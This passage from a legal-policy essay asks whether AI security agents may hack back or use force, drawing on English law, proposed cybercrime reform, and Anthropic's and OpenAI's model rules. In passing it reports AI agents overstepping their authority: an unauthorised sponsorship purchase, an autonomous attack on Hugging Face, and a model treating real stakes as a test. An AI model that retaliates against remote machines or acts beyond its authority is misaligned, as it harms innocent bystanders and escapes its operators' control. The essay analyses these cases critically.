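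The Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, had already promised a defence in December 2025. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning, which means checking from outside how systems connected to the internet respond. A researcher would have to stop as soon as he found a weakness, without confirming that it was real. He would also have to be a British national, hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council and carry out the test in person. Officials estimated that around 300 people, or about 0.4% of the workforce, had that accreditation. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

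The wholesaler's agent would fail nearly all of these conditions. It has no nationality or accreditation, and its manager is asleep while it works, so the manager is not doing the testing in person. The Record notes that the plans did not address AI agents. Even an accredited British researcher working in person would gain no right to hack back, because entering an attacker's machine would remain a crime.

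That limit is deliberate. In 2023 the previous government wrote that any new defence must not provide cover for hack back, and the present one is reportedly worried about giving criminals an excuse. An intruder caught inside somebody's network could say he was investigating an attack. The CyberUp Campaign does not ask for a right to hack back either.

Security researchers have to trust prosecutors to be sensible. One told The Record that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and admitted it to a senior police officer, who told them not to worry because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. An operator could hardly instruct an agent to rely on that kind of reassurance.

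### The hospital and the ransomware gang

The best British argument for going further starts with the attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for large hospitals in south London. In June 2024 a Russian group called Qilin attacked it with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The hospitals had to cancel more than 800 operations, and the NHS appealed nationally for blood donors. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

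*An Accreditation Model for Private Sector Offensive Cyber Operations*, an essay for the defence think tank RUSI by a fellow named as Daniel G., argues that the law made this worse. Private security firms identified the group within days and mapped the servers it was using, but the 1990 Act prevented them from disrupting those servers. The essay, which gives the author's view and not RUSI's, proposes licensing some firms to do so.

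The licences would have three levels. A firm at the lowest level could map an attacker's servers and collect information about its tools. A firm at the next level could engage with those systems to gather intelligence or watch an operation in progress. A firm at the highest level could disrupt them, with government approval beforehand and a review afterwards. The model is CHECK, an existing scheme under which the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test sensitive government systems. CHECK requires security clearance, professional qualifications and mandatory reporting, and the centre inspects some of the work at random.

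Much of the argument for licences is that the state lacks capacity. The National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the period covered by its 2025 review, more than twice as many as the year before, and the state's own offensive unit is not yet fully staffed. The RUSI paper also argues that private disruption is already happening and that licences would bring order to it. Google and Microsoft, for example, have taken down criminal networks through American civil courts, a route that only very large companies can afford.

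The hospital example supports the proposal less well than it first seems to. The hospitals cancelled operations because Synnovis's own computers had stopped working, and disabling Qilin's servers some days later would probably not have unlocked them. It might have delayed the publication of patients' data, if the group had kept only one copy. A better argument is that disabling a gang's servers could protect its next victim. A firm that had disabled Qilin's servers in May might have prevented the attack in June. But that would have been a planned operation against a known gang, with officials checking the target, so it does not support letting a warehouse's software retaliate at 2 a.m. Even if Parliament adopted the whole scheme, the wholesaler would not hold a licence, and its agent could at most pass its records to a firm that did.

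If patients are in danger, the defender might also have an older defence called duress of circumstances, which can excuse somebody who breaks the law to avoid death or serious injury, if they have reasonable grounds for fearing it. The defence would not cover breaking the law to protect a customer list.

### Whose machine is it?

When somebody steals data over the internet, the machine that receives it often belongs to another victim. The Home Office describes botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals use without the owners' knowledge. In one case criminals had infected an estimated 1.5 million systems. Suppose the wholesaler's records are going to a computer in a dentist's surgery, and the agent disables that computer. The dentist loses a day of appointments, while the thief switches to another infected machine within minutes.

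Careful people make this kind of mistake too. According to a RUSI publication, a Microsoft operation also disrupted millions of legitimate web addresses, even though the company had engineers, lawyers and a court's authorisation.

An attacker can also choose who takes the blame. Someone who wants to damage a rival could take over one of the rival's computers and use it to attack a company known to strike back, so that the company retaliates against the rival. Orin Kerr, an American scholar of computer crime, has compared this to a bank shot in pool, where a ball reaches its target by bouncing off the cushion. The trick would work particularly well against an automated defender, because the attacker could provoke it a few times beforehand to learn what makes it strike back.

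Striking back could also escalate a conflict, because some criminal groups have links to governments. The RUSI paper describes how Russia directs supposedly independent hackers while China hires commercial contractors. A private company that disabled one of their servers might unknowingly interfere with a state's operation, and the foreign government might assume that Britain had ordered the strike. The paper argues that licensing would reduce this danger by giving ministers more control and a wider choice of responses. That may be right for a few supervised firms, but the argument doesn't apply to thousands of agents acting without any official's knowledge. Two agents could even end up fighting each other if each mistook the other's defensive measures for a new attack.

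In 2023 the Home Office proposed giving the police the power to take over internet domains that criminals were using. An agency would first have to convince a court that the domain supported crime and that suspending it would reduce the threat or significantly help an investigation. The person who had registered the domain could appeal, and could seek compensation if the seizure was wrongful. The dentist would have none of these protections against the wholesaler's agent.

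### Three American lawyers on stolen data

American law raises a similar problem, because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access "without authorization" and has no express exception for victims. In 2012, three lawyers debated on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy whether victims might still have a right to hack back.

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, focused on the word "authorization", which the statute does not define. He argued that a company has rights in its own data, so it could be said to have some authority to follow that data onto a thief's computer. Kerr replied that the statute protects computers, so permission must come from whoever controls the computer, regardless of whose data is on it.

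Eugene Volokh, a law professor and the blog's founder, suggested that American courts might read the traditional defence of property into the computer statute, so that a victim could take reasonable steps to stop an attack. Courts already allow self-defence even though most federal criminal statutes do not mention it. Volokh had earlier objected to people who dismissed hacking back as vigilantism, because the law has long let owners use some force to protect their goods. He was less sure whether hacking back was a good idea. Kerr doubted that the defence extended to computer crimes and thought that too many innocent people would get hurt.

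Baker's argument has some basis in the English statute. Section 17 refers to control over access to a "program or data", so the wholesaler could claim to control access to its customer records wherever they were. To reach them, however, the agent would have to get past the remote machine's login and into its file system, and the wholesaler has no authority over either. The argument does not justify deleting files or disabling the machine, because section 3 requires the consent of someone responsible for the computer. It would also have the odd result that a record company could search any home computer that might contain a pirated song.

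Volokh's argument is harder to answer, since English judges also developed the defence of property without needing each statute to mention it. Suppose an English court accepted the argument and applied the ordinary tests to an agent that believed a remote laptop belonged to a thief who was taking the details of 50,000 customers. A jury might well think it reasonable to disable the laptop. The same reasoning would excuse the agent if the laptop turned out to belong to an innocent person, such as an auditor or a dentist, as long as the agent's belief was honest.

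Requiring a reasonable belief would help, but the agent still could not judge whether striking back was proportionate. It can estimate the loss it wants to prevent, but it has almost no idea of the harm it would cause, because a network address doesn't show whether a machine holds somebody's holiday photographs or runs a hospital's appointments. In the loading bay, by contrast, a camera shows the agent one man and what he is standing next to, so it can make a fair guess at what the shutter would do to him.

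The agent can usually find out whether it has permission. The wholesaler knows which computers it controls and can list them weeks in advance. If a machine is not on the list, the agent does not have permission, and it can establish this without deciding who the thief is.

Congress has been reluctant to give hacking victims more freedom to strike back. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have let victims who first notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify him or interrupt his attack, but not destroy other people's data there. The bill died in committee twice, according to RUSI. A 2025 bill to revive letters of marque, the licences under which governments once let private ships attack enemy vessels, has also stalled.

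### Defenders that stay on their own machines

Military researchers have accepted a tighter limit than the law requires. In 2018 the US Army Research Laboratory published a design by Alexander Kott and colleagues for software agents that would protect military computers and vehicles from hostile software. An enemy might jam communications, so the agent would often have to choose and carry out its responses without human help. It might have to delete or quarantine programs, but the design allows such destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs, and only under rules of engagement set by people.

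Kott and colleagues acknowledged that even this could lead the agent to delete important data or break the computer it was guarding. They thought a military force would have to weigh that risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. The damage would at least fall on the side that chose to use the agent. A wholesaler faces nothing as bad as a battlefield attack, so it has a weaker case for giving its agent wider powers.

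The army's boundary differs slightly from the legal one. If the agent runs on the accounts server, the army rule would stop it from quarantining a file on the warehouse manager's computer, although the wholesaler owns both machines and can permit this. The rule could also be too loose for a business that rents space on a server, because running on a machine does not give the agent permission to interfere with the hosting company's software or other customers' files. An operator would do better to combine the two by giving the agent a list of systems and the most drastic action it may take on each.

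A real attack in 2026 involved AI on both sides. *AI vs AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, describes how an autonomous agent carried out an entire attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face's automated systems detected suspicious activity. Language models then helped its staff reconstruct what had happened, identify which credentials the attacker had compromised, and distinguish real damage from decoys. This work took hours instead of the usual days.

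CMS calls this fighting back, but a company can do everything on that list by examining its own systems. Hugging Face used its speed to find out what the intruder had reached, which tells a company which passwords to cancel. A fast response therefore doesn't require hacking back, though people often defend hacking back by arguing that only a machine can respond quickly enough to another machine. The decoys are another reason for restraint. An attacker that leaves false trails inside its victim's network can leave one that points to somebody else's computer, which an agent with permission to retaliate might then attack.

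One incident is not enough to judge how well such defences work in general, and the attacker did get in. A good investigation also does not recover what an attacker has copied. CMS gives the fairly ordinary advice to check sensitive requests independently, practise responding to incidents, and settle in contracts who bears which losses. It also recommends containing incidents quickly, which an agent can often do without leaving its operator's systems.

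### Four responses to the copied records

The wholesaler's agent has four main ways to respond when the unknown account starts copying records:

| Response | Whose permission it needs | Likely effect if the account is the auditor's |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | The wholesaler's | He loses some working time |
| Block the connection at the wholesaler's firewall | The wholesaler's | He loses access, and so may others who share his network address |
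| Open or delete the copies on the remote machine | The remote machine's owner's | The agent sees his other clients' files, or destroys his work |
| Disable the remote machine | The remote machine's owner's | His firm may have to stop work |

The middle column would be the same if the account belonged to a thief. The agent's most likely mistake is about who is behind the account, and here that mistake cannot give it permission it lacks. Under a standard based only on reasonable force, the last two responses would depend on the agent's judgement of who is behind the account.

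Changing the password may not end a session that is already open, so to suspend the account properly, the agent should also close the session and cancel any access keys that go with it. It could instead suspend only part of the account, such as access to the customer database but not the ledgers, so that the auditor can carry on with some of his work while somebody checks who he is. The agent should save the logs too, since they may clear him.

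Blocking a connection does more harm to bystanders, because everyone in an office may share one network address, and a mobile phone company may put many customers behind a single one. A block that expires after an hour unless a person renews it limits the harm.

The wholesaler still has its data, so the agent does not need to retrieve it. The wholesaler wants the thief not to have it, which would mean deleting every copy, including any that he has already moved elsewhere. Going in to look for the copies would put the agent's operator at risk of committing the section 1 offence. Deleting them would bring in section 3, and might also destroy the best evidence against the thief. The wholesaler could take the slower route of asking the company that hosts the data to remove it, or asking a court for an order. In *Clarkson plc v Person or Persons Unknown* (2018), a shipbroking company won an injunction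 against a hacker it could not name. A respectable hosting company will probably obey such an order even if the criminal ignores it.

Disabling the remote machine is the weakest option. It cannot recover records already taken, and the agent can stop further losses by closing the connection at its own end. If the machine is abroad, the operator could also be breaking another country's law.

### Awkward cases at the boundary

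An operator can sometimes authorise its agent to act on a computer outside its own building. If a burglar takes a wholesaler's laptop home, the wholesaler still owns it, so it can tell its agent to erase the laptop remotely. The agent should first check that it has the right laptop and that nobody at the company has lent it to someone, such as an auditor.

An agent may also exceed its permission on a system it has a login for. A supplier may let it place orders on the supplier's website without consenting to a search of the site for stolen records. In *R v Bow Street Magistrates' Court, ex parte Allison* (1999), an American Express employee was allowed to look at certain customer accounts but used the same computer system to look at others, so that accomplices could forge cards. The House of Lords held that permission to see some data did not extend to other data of the same kind. An operator's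 list should therefore record what its agent may do on each system, as well as which systems it may enter.

Decoy files are harder to classify. A business can put a false document among its records that contacts the business over the internet when somebody opens it, which reveals the network address of the reader's computer. It is difficult to call this a break-in if the document only contains a picture that the reader's own software fetches in the normal way, but it clearly is one if the document installs a program that searches the reader's files. An agent can avoid this question by adding an invented customer to the database, with an email address that the business monitors. Any message to that address is a sign that the list has leaked, so the agent can detect the leak without accessing anybody else's computer.

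An action can also do harm when the agent has permission to take it. The wholesaler is free to shut down its own network, but doing so could cut off the phone that a night cleaner would need to call an ambulance. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers whose owners had all agreed to run the software. Proportion therefore still matters inside the operator's systems. It is also a better test there, because the agent can find out what depends on each machine before switching it off.

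The agent can still ask for help with computers outside the boundary. Hosting companies generally have an address for reports of abuse, and the agent can send them the time, the network address and a short extract from its logs, leaving out the customers' details. If the machine belongs to the dentist, he may learn from the report that somebody else has been using it.

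## The rules developers already write for their agents

Before the wholesaler buys an AI agent, a developer has trained its language model on rules about harm, authority and when to ask a human. Any rules the wholesaler borrows from English law have to work alongside the developer's.

The two best-known sets of rules are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec for its GPT models, last revised on 29 October 2026. Neither company promises that its models always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, quotes OpenAI's statement that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic gives a similar warning on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* and adds that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document. A model built to run security robots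 might be one of them.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but none deals with burglars. For most decisions, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the possible harm, including how likely and severe it is, whether it is reversible, and whether the people affected have consented.

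Anthropic accepts that an agent on a long task wastes time if it keeps stopping to wait for a human. It suggests that Claude send someone a question and carry on in the meantime, or make choices that a human can easily undo. But it wants "special caution about potentially destructive actions", because pausing is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. An agent that followed this advice would suspend the auditor's account while it rang the owner, and would not touch the shutter until he answered.

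Anthropic is stricter about Claude acting alone on suspicion. For now, it wants Claude to more or less rule out reporting even serious wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and points out that society has made no arrangements for AI whistleblowers. Claude can still raise its concerns with the people it works for, ask for more authority or refuse to go on. The vending machine tests and the security incidents also showed why caution is needed. Claude often cannot check what people tell it, some of them are trying to deceive it, and every copy of a model is liable to make the same mistake.

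The contractor is not one of Claude's "principals", Anthropic's word for those whose instructions Claude follows. Anthropic still asks Claude to treat outsiders decently and not to harm or deceive them on a principal's behalf. It also wants Claude to be more careful about harm it causes directly than about harm that results from someone else's free choice. By that measure, lowering the shutter on the contractor is worse than alerting a guard who then loses his temper and hurts him.

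### What OpenAI asks of GPT

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the Spec around five values. One is minimising harm, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected.

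OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in what it calls a chain of command. In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) put "root" rules, which nobody can override, at the top. Below them came OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Most root rules are prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model "should default to inaction". In that version, OpenAI also told models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gave vigilantism as an example.

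Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but some of the changes he describes would matter in the loading bay. OpenAI now tells GPT not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden act, so an agent that may not use the shutter may not ask the building's management software to lower it either. OpenAI has also moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A wholesaler could then tell his agent to disregard the risk of scratching vans, though he still could not override the root rules.

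Another new root-level rule seems to address agents that mistake reality for a test. GPT should assume that any side effects it causes are real, even when there are signs of a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since the direct effects must be real as well. If the agent lowers the shutter to hit the contractor, for example, his broken foot is a direct effect.

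The exception for explicit instructions could also cause trouble, because the people who set up an agent can be wrong, as they were in Anthropic's security tests. Anthropic already asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly did the opposite, so a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

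### The developers' rules beside the English tests

| | English criminal law | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief required | Honest belief | No fixed test, but more caution when information is poor | No fixed test, but side effects count as real unless someone has said otherwise |
| Limit on harm | Force must be reasonable on the facts as the defender believed them | A few absolute bans, then a weighing of likely harms | Root rules, then foreseeable consequences |
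| Alternatives | Usually one factor among several | Ask, object, decline or choose something reversible | Ask for clarification or offer something safer |
| Who decides | The defender, then a jury | The people Claude works for, within Anthropic's limits | Whoever ranks highest in the chain of command |

The developers are stricter than English law about some mild actions. Nobody in England needs a defence for ringing the police, yet Anthropic's rule on unauthorised reporting might make a Claude agent hesitate to do it. Anthropic wrote the rule mainly for misconduct by the people Claude works with, and the wholesaler can remove the doubt by authorising the agent to report intruders. The agent that wrote to the FBI about a $2 fee shows why a developer might want the wholesaler to make that decision.

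OpenAI's preference for inaction may also be stricter than English law. Suppose an intruder attacks a night cleaner and the agent can stop him only by knocking him over. A human guard could lawfully do that. An agent that saw a conflict between hurting one person and leaving another in danger might do nothing to protect the cleaner.

English law gives orders less weight than the developers do. Anthropic asks Claude to hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones, so an instruction from the wholesaler makes a Claude agent somewhat more willing to act. An instruction makes much less difference for a human guard, because an employer's order is no defence to a charge of assault.

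Neither company provides a rule for mistakes of fact. If the agent locked in a contractor it reasonably mistook for a burglar, and locking in a real burglar would have been right, the wholesaler cannot learn from either document whether his agent behaved correctly. The Supreme Court found the same gap in the old police regulations. The companies also give no specific limits on force against a trespasser, which is where English law would help most.

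OpenAI's description of its root rules refers to obeying applicable laws, and Anthropic also expects Claude to follow the laws relevant to its work. Under either approach, an agent running a warehouse in Leeds should already take the English law of reasonable force into account. But a general instruction to obey the law leaves unclear what the agent should do when a law depends on the defendant's state of mind.

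### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for designing agents to obey the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would do anything for their principals, legal or not. They propose that, in high-stakes settings such as government, developers design agents to refuse actions that would be illegal if a human took them. The agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law, which would place duties directly on the agent.

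Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can now read statutes and judgments in ordinary English, so developers no longer have to choose a few rules simple enough to program.

Offences that depend on a state of mind are harder to handle. O'Keefe and colleagues consider possible approaches but do not claim to have a finished solution. The approaches include using objective standards, of the kind Ayres and Balkin propose, and looking for something that works like intention in an agent's reasoning or behaviour.

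The choice matters a great deal for the wholesaler, because some English defences, such as the one for damaging goods, depend on what the defendant himself thinks is reasonable. An agent that asked only whether a human could lawfully damage a van to save some stock would find that he could, if he sincerely thought it reasonable. The agent would then judge its plan by its own opinion, which is presumably already favourable, and go ahead.

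Honest belief has a similar defect when used as a trigger for force. A jury can usefully ask whether a defendant believed someone was a burglar, because it does not know what the defendant was thinking. An agent learns nothing by asking itself the same question, because the answer is yes whenever it has classified someone as a burglar. A test of reasonable belief would be more useful, because it would require the agent to ask whether its evidence is good enough and whether it has checked the maintenance calendar.

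The basic computer offence depends on knowing that access is unauthorised, so an agent could stay within the letter of the law by never finding out whose machine it was entering. A law-following agent would need a stricter instruction to treat a machine as off limits until it has established that it has permission.

The proposal works best as a minimum standard. An agent designed this way would refuse to break into the dentist's computer or push out a contractor eating a sandwich, however firmly the wholesaler insisted. The proposal would be less useful for choosing between lawful responses, because ruling out illegal actions does not show which legal one is wisest.

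### The Reasonable Agent

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead begins with the developer's duty of care to people whom an agent harms. In one of its motivating cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship that he had not authorised, costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

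Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer has to build four things into an agent:

- **Confirmation before high-risk acts.** The agent describes what it plans to do and waits for approval if the act is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- **Openness about uncertainty.** It shows how confident it is, and where its information came from, whenever somebody may rely on its advice for an important decision.
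- **Grounding.** It keeps checking during a task that it is still doing what the user wanted. This can include verifying facts against an outside source.
- **Logs.** Whoever controls the records keeps a tamper-evident account of instructions, actions and approvals.

A court would check whether these features existed, which is easier than deciding whether a machine's decision was reasonable. The rule on logs would also help the contractor, who cannot see what the agent knew. If records were missing or selective, a court could draw conclusions against the company that controlled them or shift the burden of proof to it.

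Read literally, the confirmation rule would require the warehouse agent to let the copying continue until the owner woke up, because suspending the auditor's account affects a third party. Yao would let a user relax the controls in advance, as long as the permission is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A wholesaler could probably approve account suspensions in advance. He could not give blanket approval for legally consequential acts, so a note reading "deal with intruders" would not cover the shutter.

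The standard also sets no limit on harm. A confirmation screen makes it clearer who decided, but the owner can still decide badly. Suppose the agent describes its plan accurately, the half-awake owner taps "approve", and the agent closes a shutter on a burglar's foot, breaking it, to save a £60 drill. If the agent's logs are in order, the developer may have met Yao's standard, but the force would still fail the English test of proportion.

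OpenAI already sells something like the first of these safeguards. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users of the company's always-on agents, called dots, decide what the agents may do on their own, and that a separate check runs before an agent acts.

### Why borrow from the courts?

Courts have tested the law of reasonable force on real disputes, many of which a developer would be unlikely to think of. Shwan Faraj mistook a man who had come to mend a time switch for a burglar, and a man charged with wounding a police officer said he had taken a police raid for an attack by criminals. Appeal judges mostly see cases in which each side has a reasonable argument. By contrast, Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in difficult cases.

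The public also has more influence over law than over a company's rules. When ministers changed the test for police misconduct, charities and the police watchdog could object on behalf of people whom officers might hurt. OpenAI can move its principle on side effects to a lower level without consulting anyone its customers' agents may lock out. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish their rules. Lawfare notes that other AI companies keep their system prompts secret (the standing instructions they give a model), while Anthropic seems to invite public review of its constitution. But in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thinks the document is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to the public.

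The contractor has probably never read section 76 either, but he has a fair idea of how strangers may treat him in a loading bay. They may challenge him and tell him to leave, but they are not allowed to break his foot for standing there, so he gives his name or walks out. He is very unlikely to know which company's model runs the warehouse, let alone what its developer has told it about third parties.

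However, English judges developed the rules mainly to decide what should happen to people who had already used force. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell judges and juries how to treat people afterwards. For example, lawmakers may want courts to excuse someone who committed a crime under threat, but not want people to rely on that excuse when they decide whether to give in.

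The rule on honest belief looks much more like a decision rule, meant for courts judging conduct afterwards. Juries acquit people who sincerely but carelessly believed they needed to use force because punishing them seems unfair, but nobody advises householders to be careless. Most householders do not think of the rule when they hear a noise downstairs, whereas an agent with section 76 in its instructions may treat a reason for not punishing people as permission to act on a careless belief.

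Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also object to the delay. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, they argue that courts answer legal questions about agents slowly and after the event, if at all. They propose registering every agent to a person or company legally responsible for it, and checking each act as it happens against machine-readable legal instruments, which could take account of the statutes and court decisions then in force.

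This could work well for a question with a clear answer, such as whether the agent has permission to enter a particular computer. It would help much less with reasonable force, because no statute or judgment gives the answer for this man and this shutter. A jury decides that afterwards, once it has heard both sides, and another jury might disagree. The software could only predict the verdict, and might do so with more confidence than the law justifies.

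Some English rules an operator might borrow are not as vague as reasonable force, though. A wholesaler can apply the rules on guard dogs and man-traps when he sets up his security, without guessing how a jury would judge it.

### One agent, several countries

A developer that wanted to train reasonable force into a model for worldwide use would have to choose which country's version to teach. The law differs even within Britain. Section 76 does not apply in Scotland, where a mistaken belief in danger must rest on reasonable grounds, as the appeal court confirmed in *Lieser v HM Advocate* (2008). If the wholesaler opened a second warehouse across the border in Dumfries, a night guard who wrongly thought he was under attack could be convicted there for a mistake that could get him acquitted in Carlisle.

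German law differs more on proportion. Under section 32 of the German Criminal Code, the main test is whether the force was necessary to stop an unlawful attack, including one on property. The harm does not generally have to be proportionate to the value of what the defender is protecting, although courts refuse the defence when the imbalance is extreme. Texas allows an owner, in some circumstances, to use deadly force to stop a theft at night.

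An agent that followed local law would become more dangerous in places that allow more force, though its cameras would be no better at telling a contractor from an intruder. The developer could instead set one low limit on harm for every country and let operators add stricter local rules. The developer would lose little, because these laws mostly permit owners to use force rather than require it. For example, a Texan wholesaler would not break the law by using an agent that never hurts a thief.

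### If a human may use force, may the agent?

Texas law also gives a reason to doubt that a human's permission to use force passes to a machine. Section 9.44 of the state's Penal Code allows a device that protects land or goods only if the owner did not design it to cause death or serious injury and does not know that it creates a substantial risk of either. An owner who might lawfully have shot a thief himself therefore cannot set a device to do it for him. The section also judges the owner's decision by what he reasonably believed when he installed the device, rather than when it operated.

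Texas lawmakers had simpler machines in mind than an AI agent. But the section shows that even a legal system that is unusually generous to owners can decide separately whether they may use force in person and whether they may automate it.

Criminal lawyers often distinguish justified acts, which were right in the circumstances, from excused acts, which were wrong but for which the person does not deserve blame. English law covers both with a single defence. When a jury acquits a householder who panicked and hit a harmless visitor, it is mostly excusing him, and his panic gives nobody else a reason to hit visitors. A designer who looks only at the acquittal could easily mistake the excuse for a rule about how to treat visitors.

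Some people must also meet stricter legal requirements than others. A security firm can lawfully supply a guard to the warehouse only if he holds a licence, which requires training and a criminal record check. No comparable requirement appears to exist for the agent. If it is to do a guard's work, it makes sense to compare what it may do with what a trained guard may do, and its operator should have test results showing that it can do the job as safely as a trained guard.

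A justification transfers more easily to an agent. If the intruder is strangling the night cleaner, the reason for stopping him is to protect her, and that reason applies whether a guard or a machine intervenes. The wholesaler could reasonably authorise the agent to push the attacker away with a patrol robot if tests had shown that the robot could do it without injuring the cleaner.
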